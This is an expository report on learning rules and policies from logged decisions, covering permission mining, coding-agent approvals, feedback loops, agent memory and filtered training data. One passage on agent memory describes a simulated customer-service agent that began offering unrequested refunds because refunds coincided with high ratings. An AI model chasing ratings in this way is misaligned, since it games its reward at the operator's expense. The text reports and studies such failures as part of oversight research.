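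In a simulated telecom help desk, the calculated decisions solved 79% of tasks without any model. When a model handled the turns the rules did not cover, the small model Qwen3.8-27B went from solving 29% of tasks to 96%, with 93% fewer model calls. Claude Opus 5.5 already solved 96%, so it benefited mainly from a cut of about 98% in calls and cost. Writing the calculated policy into the prompt made the models more accurate but no more efficient, because they still had to decide every turn. Language models played the customers, and real customers may vary more. The method helped little with software repair, where most of the work is writing code rather than choosing the next action.

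A tree needs conditions that software can evaluate, but some refund conditions depend on reading text or looking at a picture. *SemTree* (2026) describes trees in which a separate model answers questions such as whether a photograph shows damage. After each round, a language model reads the cases the tree got wrong and proposes eight new questions. If a path ends without a clear answer, the case goes to a person.

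### Mining permissions from access logs

Companies often want to replace years of individually granted permissions with a few general rules. Xu and Stoller (2014), in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, describe an algorithm that derives such rules from a log of who did what to which file. It starts with one log entry and writes a narrow rule that covers it. It then tries to replace particular names with relationships, such as "the user teaches the course this gradebook belongs to". Once its rules cover the whole log, it merges and simplifies them. It scores the resulting set as follows, with lower scores being better:

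Q = size + wₒ × (unlogged permissions granted / number of users) + wᵤ × (share of log entries not covered)

The weights wₒ and wᵤ set the penalties for granting too much and too little, respectively. Some permissions that don't appear in the log are still necessary, because people don't use everything they are entitled to during the period it covers.

In the paper's example, a lecturer adds and reads scores in a course gradebook, and a teaching assistant adds one. The algorithm produces the rule that anyone who teaches a course may add and read scores in its gradebook. This rule lets the assistant read scores, although the log contains no instance of the assistant doing so. The original policy did allow it, but nobody could have known that from the log.

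The greater danger is that a log records what the system allowed, which may include things it should have prevented. If the retailer's card check had failed for a week and the agent had sent 50 refunds to different cards, the algorithm could infer that such refunds are permitted. Xu and Stoller's method flags weak or rarely used rules as possible mistakes, but this won't catch a mistake that people make every day.

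Kumar, Sundaram and Sural (2026), in *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs*, use the term "policy drift" for the growing gap between intended and actual permissions. Their system has a language model translate the rules mined from audit logs into plain language so that managers can compare them with what they intended. The managers approve a summary, but the computer enforces the formal rule, so if the summary leaves out a condition, they may approve something they have not seen. It would be safer to show them a few requests that the rule allows and a few that it blocks.

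### Rules from a user's past approvals

Coding agents ask for permission so often that users have a strong incentive to turn approvals into rules. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a user who approves a shell command can choose "Yes, don't ask again", which permanently permits that command in that project. According to Anthropic, a rule saved from a prompt covers only what is named in the option the user chose. The rules still build up. In *Learning In Public*, Nadel describes finding a settings file full of redundant and overly permissive entries and asking the agent to help clean it up.

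Claude Code can also propose rules from past sessions. Classmethod's *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve* describes a built-in command that searches up to 50 recent sessions and counts the tool calls. It keeps only calls that read data and excludes any that could run arbitrary code. It then lists up to 20 that appeared at least three times and adds them to the project's settings. The filter is important because frequency shows that a rule would save time, but not that it is safe.

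Approvals are weak evidence of safety if people barely read the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. A better test is whether people notice a dangerous command. According to the software vendor Hyrax, Anthropic ran such a test, and people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier stopped 89%. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it published these results to support replacing most prompts with the classifier, but the gap is very large.

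If a person misses a dangerous command 86.4% of the time and each request is independent, the chance of approving it three times in a row is about 64%, so three approvals are little better evidence that the command is safe than one. The retailer should be equally wary of a rule based on reviewers who approve hundreds of refunds a day. The retailer could add a few known frauds to their queue to measure how many they catch.

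### Rules that language models write from experts' decisions

Language models can also draft the rules themselves from past cases. In *Trace2Policy*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this at a large Chinese parcel carrier, where auditors approve or reject appeals about who is liable for damaged goods. Software recorded two expert auditors at work, and a language model turned 476 of their decisions into 62 written rules.

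With the first draft of the rules, five models averaged 69.2% correct on 111 test cases, compared with 70.3% without the rules. The team then improved the rules over eight rounds. In each round, a model applied the rules to known cases, and the team sorted its errors by whether no rule covered the case, a rule gave the wrong answer, or two rules conflicted. They grouped errors with the same cause, corrected the rules, and checked that cases the model had previously gotten right were still right.

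Some errors came from facts that no document mentioned. For example, the auditors' screen showed the current liability code, not the original, so a case might already have been changed by the time the agent read it. Accuracy fell from 90% to 70% in the round that exposed this problem, and recovered after the team told the agent to rely on what the reviewer had written.

After eight rounds, average accuracy on the 111 cases was 78.9%, but the team had used those cases to improve the rules. On 139 new cases, Claude Opus 4.6 approved or rejected correctly 82.7% of the time without rules and 77.2% with the refined rules. The rules did raise its accuracy in assigning categories, from 36.7% to 48.0%. A strong model may follow a poor rule even when its own judgement would have been better.

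The carrier used a version of the rules written as ordinary program code. On 1,462 cases set aside for testing, it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 76.6% for approving every appeal. Unlike blanket approval, the program could identify some appeals that deserved rejection. Zha and colleagues warn that the auditors saw the program's answer before giving their own, which may have made the program look more accurate than it was.

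The program approved any case that no rule settled. When the team sent these cases to Claude Opus 4.6 instead, accuracy fell by 1.0 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of cases because the model rejected too many. In Vatsa and Eiers's telecom simulation, by contrast, using the model raised the success rate well above 79%. The retailer should therefore test what happens to requests outside its rules as carefully as it tests the rules.

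### Rules from corrections: Decision Context

A correction to an agent usually lasts only until the conversation ends. A reviewer who tells the refund agent to ask for a photograph whenever a customer reports damage might have to repeat the instruction the next day. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) compares five ways of carrying such corrections over to later cases, each building on the ones before.

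| Approach | What the agent receives | Compliance | Added tokens per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | Pieces of past conversations that resemble the new request | 55% | 1,705 |
| Annotated retrieval | Similar pieces with labels, and how often people corrected each kind of action | 63% | 1,063 |
| Linked records | Past decisions linked to the people, subjects and corrections involved | 70% | 1,651 |
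| Self-assessment | The same, plus rules that a model writes from failed tool calls | 82% | 1,641 |
| Compiled rules | Short instructions, each supplied when it applies | 95% | 159 |

In the last approach, a language model reads a chain of corrections from one person and writes the final version as a direct instruction. It also identifies when the agent would have needed that instruction to avoid the mistake. The agent receives general rules, such as how to format an amount, at the start of a task, and conditional rules after a tool call returns the information that triggers them. For refunds, the agent would receive the instruction to ask for a photograph after reading that the item was damaged.

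The test used 71 scenarios in financial analysis and customer support to measure whether an agent applied a lesson from one company to another. The lesson came from a person's correction or, in some scenarios, only from the agent's own failed tool calls. Each scenario ran five times, and a language model and some fixed checks scored the results. With no memory, the agent complied 10% of the time. The approaches differed most in the scenarios without human correction, where linked records scored 0%, self-assessment 78% and compiled rules 90%.

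Adding a one-sentence explanation to each rule did not improve compliance and sometimes made it slightly worse. Vahdat and Vaezipoor suggest that a reason gives the model a basis for overriding the rule. This could be useful when the rule doesn't fit the case, so an operator has to choose between obedience and judgement. An operator that wants certainty is better off putting the rule in the governing layer, because even at 95% compliance the agent ignores about one instruction in 20.

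Other methods turn an agent's experience into different kinds of guidance. Agent Workflow Memory extracts reusable workflows, and Memp writes step-by-step procedures. ACE maintains a playbook that the agent reads, while SkillRevise repairs written skills by running them again. Many of these methods learn from which attempts succeeded, whereas Decision Context needs only corrections and signs of failure in the agent's own work. On the 71 scenarios, Agent Workflow Memory scored 34% and Memp 49%. This comparison favours Decision Context, because its creators designed the test and adapted the two older methods, which were originally meant to help agents complete tasks. Several things also changed at once between the 55% and 95% results, so the increase doesn't show how much each contributed.

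Compliance measures how faithfully the agent follows corrections, not whether they are right. If a reviewer wrongly tells the agent to refuse all refunds on sale items, an agent that always does so gets full marks. When corrections conflict, the system follows the person making the request if they gave one of the conflicting corrections, and otherwise follows the majority. That may suit formatting preferences, but it would be a poor way to set refund policy, because whether a customer gets a refund could depend on which employee was using the agent. The retailer should have one person approve any rule that affects customers.

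### Testing and enforcing the rules

A new rule is much easier to replay than a new model, because the same inputs always give the same answer and the replay can continue as long as the record contains every field the rule uses. Commercial software already replays rules for access permissions. Solozobov describes a Styra product that runs past decisions through changed policies or data, and a Permit.io product that repeats old permission checks against a chosen version of the rules. Both work with Open Policy Agent, a program that applies written rules to requests.

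Suppose the retailer wants to raise its review threshold from $200 to $300. It replays the month and finds that 450 of the 1,000 reviewed refunds would no longer need a reviewer. Reviewers had approved 300 of these and rejected 150, so the new threshold would change 150 decisions. Since the outcomes of those 150 refunds are unknown, someone should read a sample of them before the retailer raises the threshold.

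The replay also has to use the information available on the day of each request. Suppose a rule approves refunds for customers with no fraud reports. If the software checks today's customer database, it will find reports about the refunds it is replaying. The rule will refuse those refunds and appear to predict fraud perfectly, although none of the reports existed when the customers made their requests.

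Running the rule on live requests without enforcing it can expose problems that a replay misses. For example, the delivery date may be in every stored record but arrive an hour after the customer writes, so the field is often empty when the rule runs live. The retailer can also compare the rule's decisions with those of its staff and investigate the differences. If it finds no serious problem, it can enforce the rule for a tenth of matching requests, then for all of them, while keeping a simple way to turn it off.

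The review date should allow enough time to collect useful evidence. If the retailer pays 300 refunds a month under the $30 rule, three months without fraud would lower the upper bound on the fraud rate from about 1% to about 0.33%. But thieves may learn that refunds under $30 go through automatically. If the fraud rate rose to 5%, the retailer would expect about 15 frauds a month. It should therefore check the early fraud reports each week and suspend the rule if they rise sharply, without waiting for the review date.

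## When past decisions shape the next records

Once the retailer enforces a rule, the rule affects the later evidence about it, which creates a feedback loop. If the rule refuses a kind of request, the retailer gets no more outcomes for that kind, and its next model has to learn to make decisions from the rest.

### How the loop narrows what the retailer sees

Suppose the retailer sells 100 types of product, each with 40 paid refunds a month and a true fraud rate of 2%. It retrains its model every month, and the model stops approving refunds for any type where more than 5% of last month's refunds were fraudulent.

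1. The model approves refunds for all 100 types, and the retailer sees their outcomes.
2. By chance, about five types have three or more frauds among their 40 refunds.
3. The next model refuses refunds for those five types.
4. The retailer gets no more outcomes for them, so nothing corrects the mistake. Meanwhile, chance closes a few of the remaining 95.

After a year, the model would be refusing refunds for about 43 of the 100 types, although none is riskier than the others. These mistaken refusals stay in place. It does much less harm when a risky type happens to show no fraud one month, because the model keeps paying those refunds and the mistake tends to be corrected when frauds turn up later.

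### Two groups with the same fraud rate

The same thing can happen when the retailer chooses which paid refunds to audit. Suppose 5% of refunds are fraudulent in each of two customer groups, A and B. The retailer's records show six past frauds in group A and four in group B, a difference that could easily be chance. The retailer can audit 100 refunds a month.

Dividing the audits in proportion to recorded frauds gives group A 60 audits and group B 40. On average, these audits uncover three frauds in group A and two in group B, bringing the recorded totals to nine and six. The expected split stays at 60 to 40 however long the audits continue.

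*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process as an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each area. Each ball stands for a recorded crime. A ball drawn at random determines where a police officer goes that day, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. When both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of each colour is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting numbers of balls. If the retailer chose its audits one at a time in this way, group A's final share would average 60%, with a 95% range from 30% to 86%. The split would depend on the old records and the luck of the first few audits, and the true fraud rates would have no influence.

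The result is worse if the retailer sends every audit to the group with more recorded frauds. Group A then gains about five recorded frauds a month and group B gains none.

| | Recorded frauds, group A | Recorded frauds, group B | Group A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| After one month | 11 | 4 | 73% |
| After two months | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| After a year | 66 | 4 | 94% |

Ensign and colleagues also proved that if one area has a crime rate of 10% and the other 11%, proportional patrols will eventually all go to the second. But in the urn model, the ratio between the two areas' records grows only as the 0.1 power of the number recorded in the quieter area. Starting from an even split, that number would have to grow about 3.5 billion times (9¹⁰) before the second area received 90% of the patrols. When crime rates differ only slightly, the theorem therefore gives the direction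 of the drift but doesn't predict what a police force would see in practice.

The simplest correction is to count frauds per audit. Group A's three in 60 and group B's two in 40 are both 5%. Ensign and colleagues do something similar by randomly discarding a larger share of records from areas that officers visit more often. With this method, the retailer would keep 40% of group A's three frauds and 60% of group B's two, or 1.2 from each, and group A's share would fall from 60% to about 53% in a year. Weighting each fraud by the inverse of its chance of being audited has the same effect without discarding records. None of these corrections works for a group that gets no audits.

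### Evidence from predictive policing

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) is a well-known study of such a loop. Lum and Isaac took an algorithm published by PredPol, which sells crime-forecasting software to police forces, and ran it on drug crimes recorded in Oakland, California. They also combined a national health survey with a synthetic population of the city to estimate where drug users lived. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than the rest of the city. The algorithm would have sent police mainly to places already over-represented in the records and targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

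They then simulated the loop by adding 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police and feeding the extra crimes into later forecasts. The algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in the targeted places. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows what would happen if patrols found more crime, but doesn't measure how much more they find in practice.

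PredPol objected that it doesn't forecast drug crime. According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company avoids these crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. That is a fair defence of the product, but in making it the company concedes the study's main point about the data. Other critics said that people don't always take drugs at home and that PredPol uses crime reports instead of arrests. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights research group behind the study, Lum replied that the Oakland data did include reports without arrests and that the simulated loop doesn't depend on where drug users live.

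Ensign and colleagues ran their urn model on two Oakland areas where the correct share of patrols for the busier one was 56.7%. When the records contained only crimes that officers had discovered, nearly all patrols ended up in the busier area. Adding residents' reports, which don't depend on where officers patrol, greatly reduced this excess. With both kinds of record weighted equally, the paper's formula gives a long-run share of about 60%. When the researchers simulated PredPol's algorithm, the forecasts varied widely from run to run. Correcting its inputs centred the forecasts near the right ratio, though they remained noisy.

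Fraud reports from banks and customers are the retailer's equivalent of residents' reports. They come in on paid refunds whether or not anyone audits those refunds, which weakens the audit loop. Banks and customers can't report anything about refunds the retailer refused.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), a study by PredPol's founders, reports a field trial in three Los Angeles police divisions. Officers received patrol maps made by either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random each day. The algorithm used reported burglaries and car thefts. The ethnic mix of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests and recorded crime both roughly doubled inside the algorithm's target boxes, and arrests per crime were unchanged in two divisions and lower in the third.

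The trial is good evidence that the algorithm was no more biased than the analysts but, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show whether arrests were biased under both. It is also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated within the same divisions, and all the crimes went into the same history, so any distortion that built up over months would have affected both.

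The Oakland simulations, unlike the Los Angeles trial, did not use forecasts that police forces had received. The Markup (2021) later analysed such forecasts and found that they fell disproportionately on low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. A feedback loop would produce that pattern, but so could unequal reporting of crime.

### When the decision changes the world as well

The way the retailer divides its audits between the two groups changes only its records, and fraud stays at 5% in both. Other decisions change the fraud itself, as when thieves learn that refunds under $30 are approved automatically. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) develops a theory of such cases, in which deploying a model changes the population it makes predictions about.

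Let D(θ) be the data that arise once model θ is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) the model's loss on a case z. The theory distinguishes a stable model from an optimal one:

θ_stable = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_stable)

θ_optimal = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A stable model has the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each candidate is evaluated on the data it would produce.

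A model can be stable, in that its predictions match the records its own decisions produce, and still be a bad model. Suppose 1,000 new customers a month want refunds, 950 honestly and 50 fraudulently. The retailer demands an identity document whenever its model predicts a fraud rate above 8% for these customers. The check makes 60% of honest customers give up, but all the fraudsters continue because they have forged documents. That leaves 380 honest requests and 50 fraudulent ones, a fraud rate of 11.6%. A model that predicts 11.6% is therefore correct, and the retailer keeps the check. A model that predicts 5% is also correct, because without the check the rate is 5%. The first model has more than twice the squared error of the second (0.103 against 0.048), and it leads 570 honest customers to give up their refunds every month.

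Repeated retraining reaches a single stable point if ε < γ/β, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's review *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023). ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β how smoothly the loss varies. The identity check fails this condition because customers' behaviour changes abruptly when the prediction moves from just below 8% to just above it. In such cases, retraining may not settle at all. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which it alternates forever between 0 and 1 while the best answer is ½. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) points out that even when retraining settles, the result can be far from the best available.

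The two kinds of loop need different tests. Auditing a random sample would expose the false difference between groups A and B, but not the problem with the identity check, because the audit would only confirm that 11.6% of the remaining requests are fraudulent. To find the better policy, the retailer has to drop the check for some customers and see who comes back.

### Agents that reuse their own past cases

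An agent's past decisions can shape its later ones without any retraining if it keeps its past cases and reads similar ones before each new decision. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* with three agents, mostly running on the small model GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about health records, one planned a car's route, and one identified attacks on a network. The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right.

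| New cases added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model judged good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything in memory gave worse results than adding nothing new, and the difference was clear for two of the agents. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent copied the stored response, including its errors, and the copy then went into memory as another example. To confirm this, the researchers gave the driving agent the same stored cases but replaced its own routes with the correct ones. The gap between the two versions widened over time when the agent stored everything or relied on the language model's judgement.

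Filtering by outcome works well if the outcomes are right. Deleting cases that had repeatedly led to poor results raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when those cases were identified using known answers, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when the language model identified them. Xiong and colleagues had a correct answer for every task, whereas the retailer has outcomes only for paid refunds. If its agent stored only cases with a confirmed good outcome, the month would add 7,448 genuine refunds and no refusals to its memory, so an agent that copies similar cases would have only approvals to copy.

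The choice of outcome matters too. In a simulation described in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a customer-service agent learned from past conversations and their ratings. Refunds had coincided with high ratings, so the agent began offering them to customers who hadn't asked. This kind of change could be abrupt over 100 rounds of conversation, so occasional checks could easily miss its start. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes the general problem as shortcuts that track user satisfaction instead of the real objective.

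Many agents also store rules drawn from their cases, and deleting a bad rule may not remove the error. For example, the refund agent might follow a mistaken rule against refunds on sale items for a month and refuse all 300 requests for them. If someone then deleted the rule, a program searching that month's records for patterns would find that every request for a refund on a sale item was refused, and would propose the same rule again.

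In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction. Their remedy is to keep the raw records, write fresh guidance from them for each task, and discard it afterwards. They tested this with three models on simulated household tasks, shopping and science experiments, over ten rounds of 50 training tasks. Agents that discarded their guidance succeeded on 59.9% of new tasks, compared with 53.5% for agents that used only raw records and 49.0% for agents that used only stored rules. In a direct comparison, storing the guidance instead of discarding it cut Llama-4-Scout's success on household tasks from 54.7% to 26.7%, but Qwen3-Coder-Next's only from 96.0% to 92.7%.

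These results are a good reason to be careful with stored rules, but they are weaker evidence that errors in old rules carry over into new ones. The researchers labelled a rule harmful if agents did at least five percentage points worse on tasks where they retrieved it. Rules derived from harmful ones were more often harmful themselves in most of the six settings, by as much as 55 points. However, the agents may have retrieved some rules mainly for hard tasks, and the paper doesn't give the number of rules in each group. When GPT-5.5 checked each new rule before storage, an agent that relied on stored rules improved from 38.7% to 46.0% on the shopping tasks, but adding the vetted rules to the agent that discarded its guidance lowered its score from 56.0% to 44.0%.

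Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system, which turns users' corrections into rules, contains the same loop by design, because it draws new rules from conversations held under earlier ones. Their tests can't show whether errors build up, because every scenario began with an empty memory.

### A loop built on purpose

Some developers want a loop because it gives them a steady supply of training data. *Agentic Routing* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a router, software that chooses which language model handles each step of an agent's task. Every choice produces a record, the records train a better router, and the money this saves pays for more tasks, which produce more records. The paper calls this loop a data flywheel.

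Each record holds the task, the available models, the router's scores for them, its choice, and the result and cost. Another field gives the record's source, such as ordinary use, deliberate exploration or offline replay. Inverse-propensity or doubly robust weighting corrects for bias from the old router's choices. The developers deploy a new router only if it costs less for the same quality or performs better on the same budget.

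The argument for the flywheel is that it can't reinforce the router's mistakes, because the router learns from results instead of imitating its past choices. If it gives a hard step to a weak model, the failure is recorded. This is right, but only for mistakes that produce a result. If the router wrongly predicts that a cheap model can't handle refund disputes, it never sends that model any, so no result arrives to correct the prediction. The design therefore depends on the router sometimes trying other models, but much of this exploration starts only when the router is uncertain. A confident mistake could last a long time unless some choices are random.

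The starting router cut the cost per task by 43% on a set of research questions, while its score fell only from 52.36 to 52.33. There are no results for later routers trained on the accumulated records, so the flywheel is untested.

### Reviewers who come to agree with the system

Human reviewers can also create a feedback loop. If they see the agent's proposal before ruling, they may gradually defer to it, and their rulings then serve as evidence that the agent was right.

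This month the retailer's reviewers approved 600 of the 1,000 large refunds the agent proposed. Suppose that a year later they approve 800 of 1,000, although the agent and the customers have not changed. Anyone who treats approval as the correct answer will conclude that the agent's accuracy has risen from 60% to 80%. If the extra 200 refunds include 50 of the 100 fraudulent ones that reviewers used to reject, fraud among approved refunds rises from 2% to nearly 8%, but fraud reports take weeks to arrive. A model trained on the approvals in the meantime would learn to be more lenient.

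Reviewers may agree with an AI more often because they have learned when to trust it, as may have happened with the radiologists who came to reject fewer of an AI tool's findings. To distinguish learning from deference, the retailer could hide the agent's proposal for a random 100 of the large refunds each month. If reviewers stopped 40% of those refunds and 20% of the rest, the proposal would clearly be influencing them. The outcomes would show whether the influence was good. Reviews without the proposal would take longer, and some rulings would be worse because the reviewer lacked useful information.

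### Signs of a loop and what the remedies cost

The clearest sign in the audit example is that group A's share of recorded frauds climbs while the rate of frauds per audit stays at 5%. If group A were becoming more fraudulent, that rate would rise. The retailer should also investigate if a model does much better on its own records than on a random sample, if reviewers agree more often but outcomes don't improve, or if a deleted rule reappears among new proposals.

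| Remedy | What the retailer would do | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random decisions | Choose 20 of the 100 monthly audits at random | Fewer audits where fraud seems likeliest |
| Untouched comparison group | Keep 5% of customers on the old model and rules, and never train on their records | Two systems to maintain, and possibly worse service for that group |
| Tags of origin | Store the model, rules and past cases that the agent had in front of it | Useless for records made before tagging began |
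| Expiry | Drop records and rules after a set time | Loses rare cases, and doesn't stop the loop |

Making some decisions at random is the most reliable remedy for missing outcomes, and it can be done while catching almost as much fraud. If group A's true fraud rate were 10% and group B's 5%, sending all 100 monthly audits to group A would find ten frauds on average. If 20 of those audits were instead chosen at random, ten from each group, the retailer would find 9.5. However, reliable estimates take time. Ten random audits per group each month come to 120 a year, enough to measure a 5% fraud rate with a standard error of two percentage points. For requests that the retailer would otherwise refuse, the equivalent is to release some at random, which costs more.

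A comparison group shows the combined effect of everything that has changed, including changes in customers' behaviour that random audits would miss. With about 380 paid refunds a month, it would take roughly four months to detect reliably that fraud outside the group had risen from 2% to 3%. The group has to be separate in practice, because reviewers who handle both groups will carry over habits they pick up from the new model. Vahdat and Vaezipoor made a simpler comparison by running their agent without memory. Their final system passed every scenario that the agent could pass without memory, but each of their four earlier versions failed at least one of them.

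Wang and colleagues tag every record made while a rule was in the agent's context with that rule's identifier, and they keep the tag even after deleting the rule. Such tags would let the retailer leave out the 300 refusals made under the mistaken rule on sale items. But a tag shows only that the rule was available to the agent, and many of the tagged decisions may have been the same without it. If the rule was in every prompt, removing all the tagged records would leave nothing to learn from.

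Expiry is useful for outdated rules, but it can make a feedback loop worse. If every audit goes to the leading group and records expire after a year, the records of group B's four frauds disappear, and the retailer has no recorded reason to audit that group again. In one of Ensign and colleagues' simulations, each record had a 1% chance of vanishing every day, and the patrols still converged on one area. The retailer should let records expire only if random decisions keep supplying new ones for every group.

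### What the EU AI Act requires

Under Article 15 of the AI Act, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must address any such feedback loops with appropriate measures. The article doesn't prescribe a method or a limit. It also doesn't clearly cover a model that stays fixed in use until the operator replaces it with one trained on its records, although this creates the same feedback loop.

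## Learning from records made under a governing layer

If the retailer trains its next refund model on its own records, the model learns from cases that reviewers have already filtered. Fraud is 2% among paid refunds both above and below $200, so a model trained on these outcomes would learn that the amount does not predict fraud. Of the large refunds that the agent proposed to approve, 11.2% were fraudulent, but reviewers stopped 100 of the 112 frauds before payment.

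This mistake could lead the retailer to abolish the review. Suppose each review costs $3 and the average large refund is $250. Paying the 400 stopped refunds would add 100 frauds, raising the month's total from 152 to 252, and lose $25,000. If the retailer assumed those refunds were as safe as the 600 it paid, it would expect only 8 more frauds and a loss of $2,000, which is less than the $3,000 the reviews cost.

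The record becomes more misleading as reviewers get better at catching fraud. If they had stopped 400 refunds at random, about 67 frauds would have remained among the 600 paid refunds, and the fraud rate in the record would be roughly the true rate of 11.2%. If they had caught all 112 frauds, the record would contain no fraud above $200, and large refunds would look safer than small ones.

### The pneumonia case

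*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, they scored 0.86 for ranking patients by risk, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors, scored 0.77. Another program produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

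In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger for someone with pneumonia, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A model that used this pattern to decide who needed a hospital bed could have sent them home without the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

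The researchers were sure that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew ways to correct the networks for asthma but couldn't tell what similar patterns might remain, so they chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could change that weight by hand.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on one of the original datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. This model gives each factor its own score, which a doctor can view as a graph. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that early or aggressive treatment explains those two as well. A doctor can repair the model by deleting or redrawing a misleading graph, but only if someone notices that it is misleading.

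The doctors explained the asthma pattern using their own judgement, and nobody measured the effect of intensive care separately. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and reach a hospital faster. He also points out that the pattern is wrong only for some purposes. An insurer forecasting deaths under existing care would want to keep the pattern. Similarly, the retailer can use the 2% fraud rate to forecast next month's losses if the review continues, but not to decide whether to continue the review.

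This case differs from the selective labels problem because treatment changed the outcomes, but the hospitals still knew whether every patient had lived or died. A governing layer can both change outcomes and leave them missing. When a reviewer stops a refund, the retailer gets no outcome. When a reviewer insists on receiving the coat before paying, a would-be thief may send it back, and the record then shows an honest refund. Methods for filling in missing outcomes would not reveal that change, so the retailer also has to record what the reviewer did.

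### Two ways a filter hides risk

Robots make the problem easier to study, because software can calculate the safe action exactly. In Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, simulated robots learn by trial and error to cross a shared space. A safety filter checks every movement they propose and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe one:

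executed action = argmin over u of ½‖u − u_proposed‖², subject to a_c · u ≥ b_c for every constraint c

Each constraint concerns one possible collision. If h is the distance to an obstacle minus a safety margin, the simplest version requires that h shrink no faster than αh. With α = 1 per second and h = 0.5 metres, a robot may approach the obstacle at no more than 0.5 metres per second.

The filter makes different proposals look the same. A robot that proposes to approach at 0.6, 1 or 2 metres per second moves at 0.5 each time, with the same result. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. Many learning methods train a critic, a model that estimates how much reward will follow each proposal, and then steer the robot towards the proposals the critic rates highest. Because proposing 2 metres per second has always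 ended safely under the filter, the critic may rate it as highly as a safe proposal, or even higher, and the robot could then crash when the filter is removed.

Refund records can have the same fault if reviewers correct the amounts. Suppose the agent proposes refunds of $240, $400 and $900 for three coats that each cost $240, and the reviewers pay $240 every time. All three customers are satisfied, so a model trained on the proposals and their outcomes can't learn which amount was correct.

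The filter also keeps dangerous situations out of the data. Robots that never come close to a collision produce no examples of how to escape one. If a robot trained on this data runs without the filter, a small error can take it closer to an obstacle than any robot in the data came, and it has learned nothing about what to do there. The retailer's reviewers may stop a thief at the first large claim, so the records would contain few customers who had already got away with several.

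### What happened when researchers removed the filter

Gadipudi and colleagues wanted robots that could eventually work without the filter, because it needs every robot's position and proposal at once. With 20 robots, the filter took 16.9 milliseconds per step, while each robot's own policy took 0.6.

The researchers compared five ways of training policies with the filter in place, then removed the filter. In the training setting, three robots had to cross a space with four obstacles. The researchers also tested the same policies, without retraining, on teams of 16 robots with two obstacles. Each figure comes from 300 simulated runs.

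| What the robots learned from | Runs with a collision, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Runs with a collision, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals, using a standard critic | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Executed actions only | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Proposals, plus the filter's answers at synthetic dangerous states | 0% | 95.4% | 13.0% |
| Executed actions, plus the filter's answers | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% |
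| The filter's answers only | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% |

The method that learned only from executed actions never uses its critic to rate an action missing from the data. It copies the executed actions, giving more weight to those that turned out better than expected. This avoids aliasing, which may explain most of the fall from 98.3% to 8.0%, although the two methods differ in other ways. It does not address situations missing from the data, and with 16 robots every run had a collision.

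The researchers supplied those situations by generating states in which robots were close to an obstacle or another robot and moving towards it. They used the filter to find the correct action in each state and trained the policy to copy it. No robot had to carry out a dangerous action, so training caused no collisions. Training on these states removed every collision in the three-robot setting, even for the method that learned from proposals. The choice of learning method then mattered mainly for the larger team.

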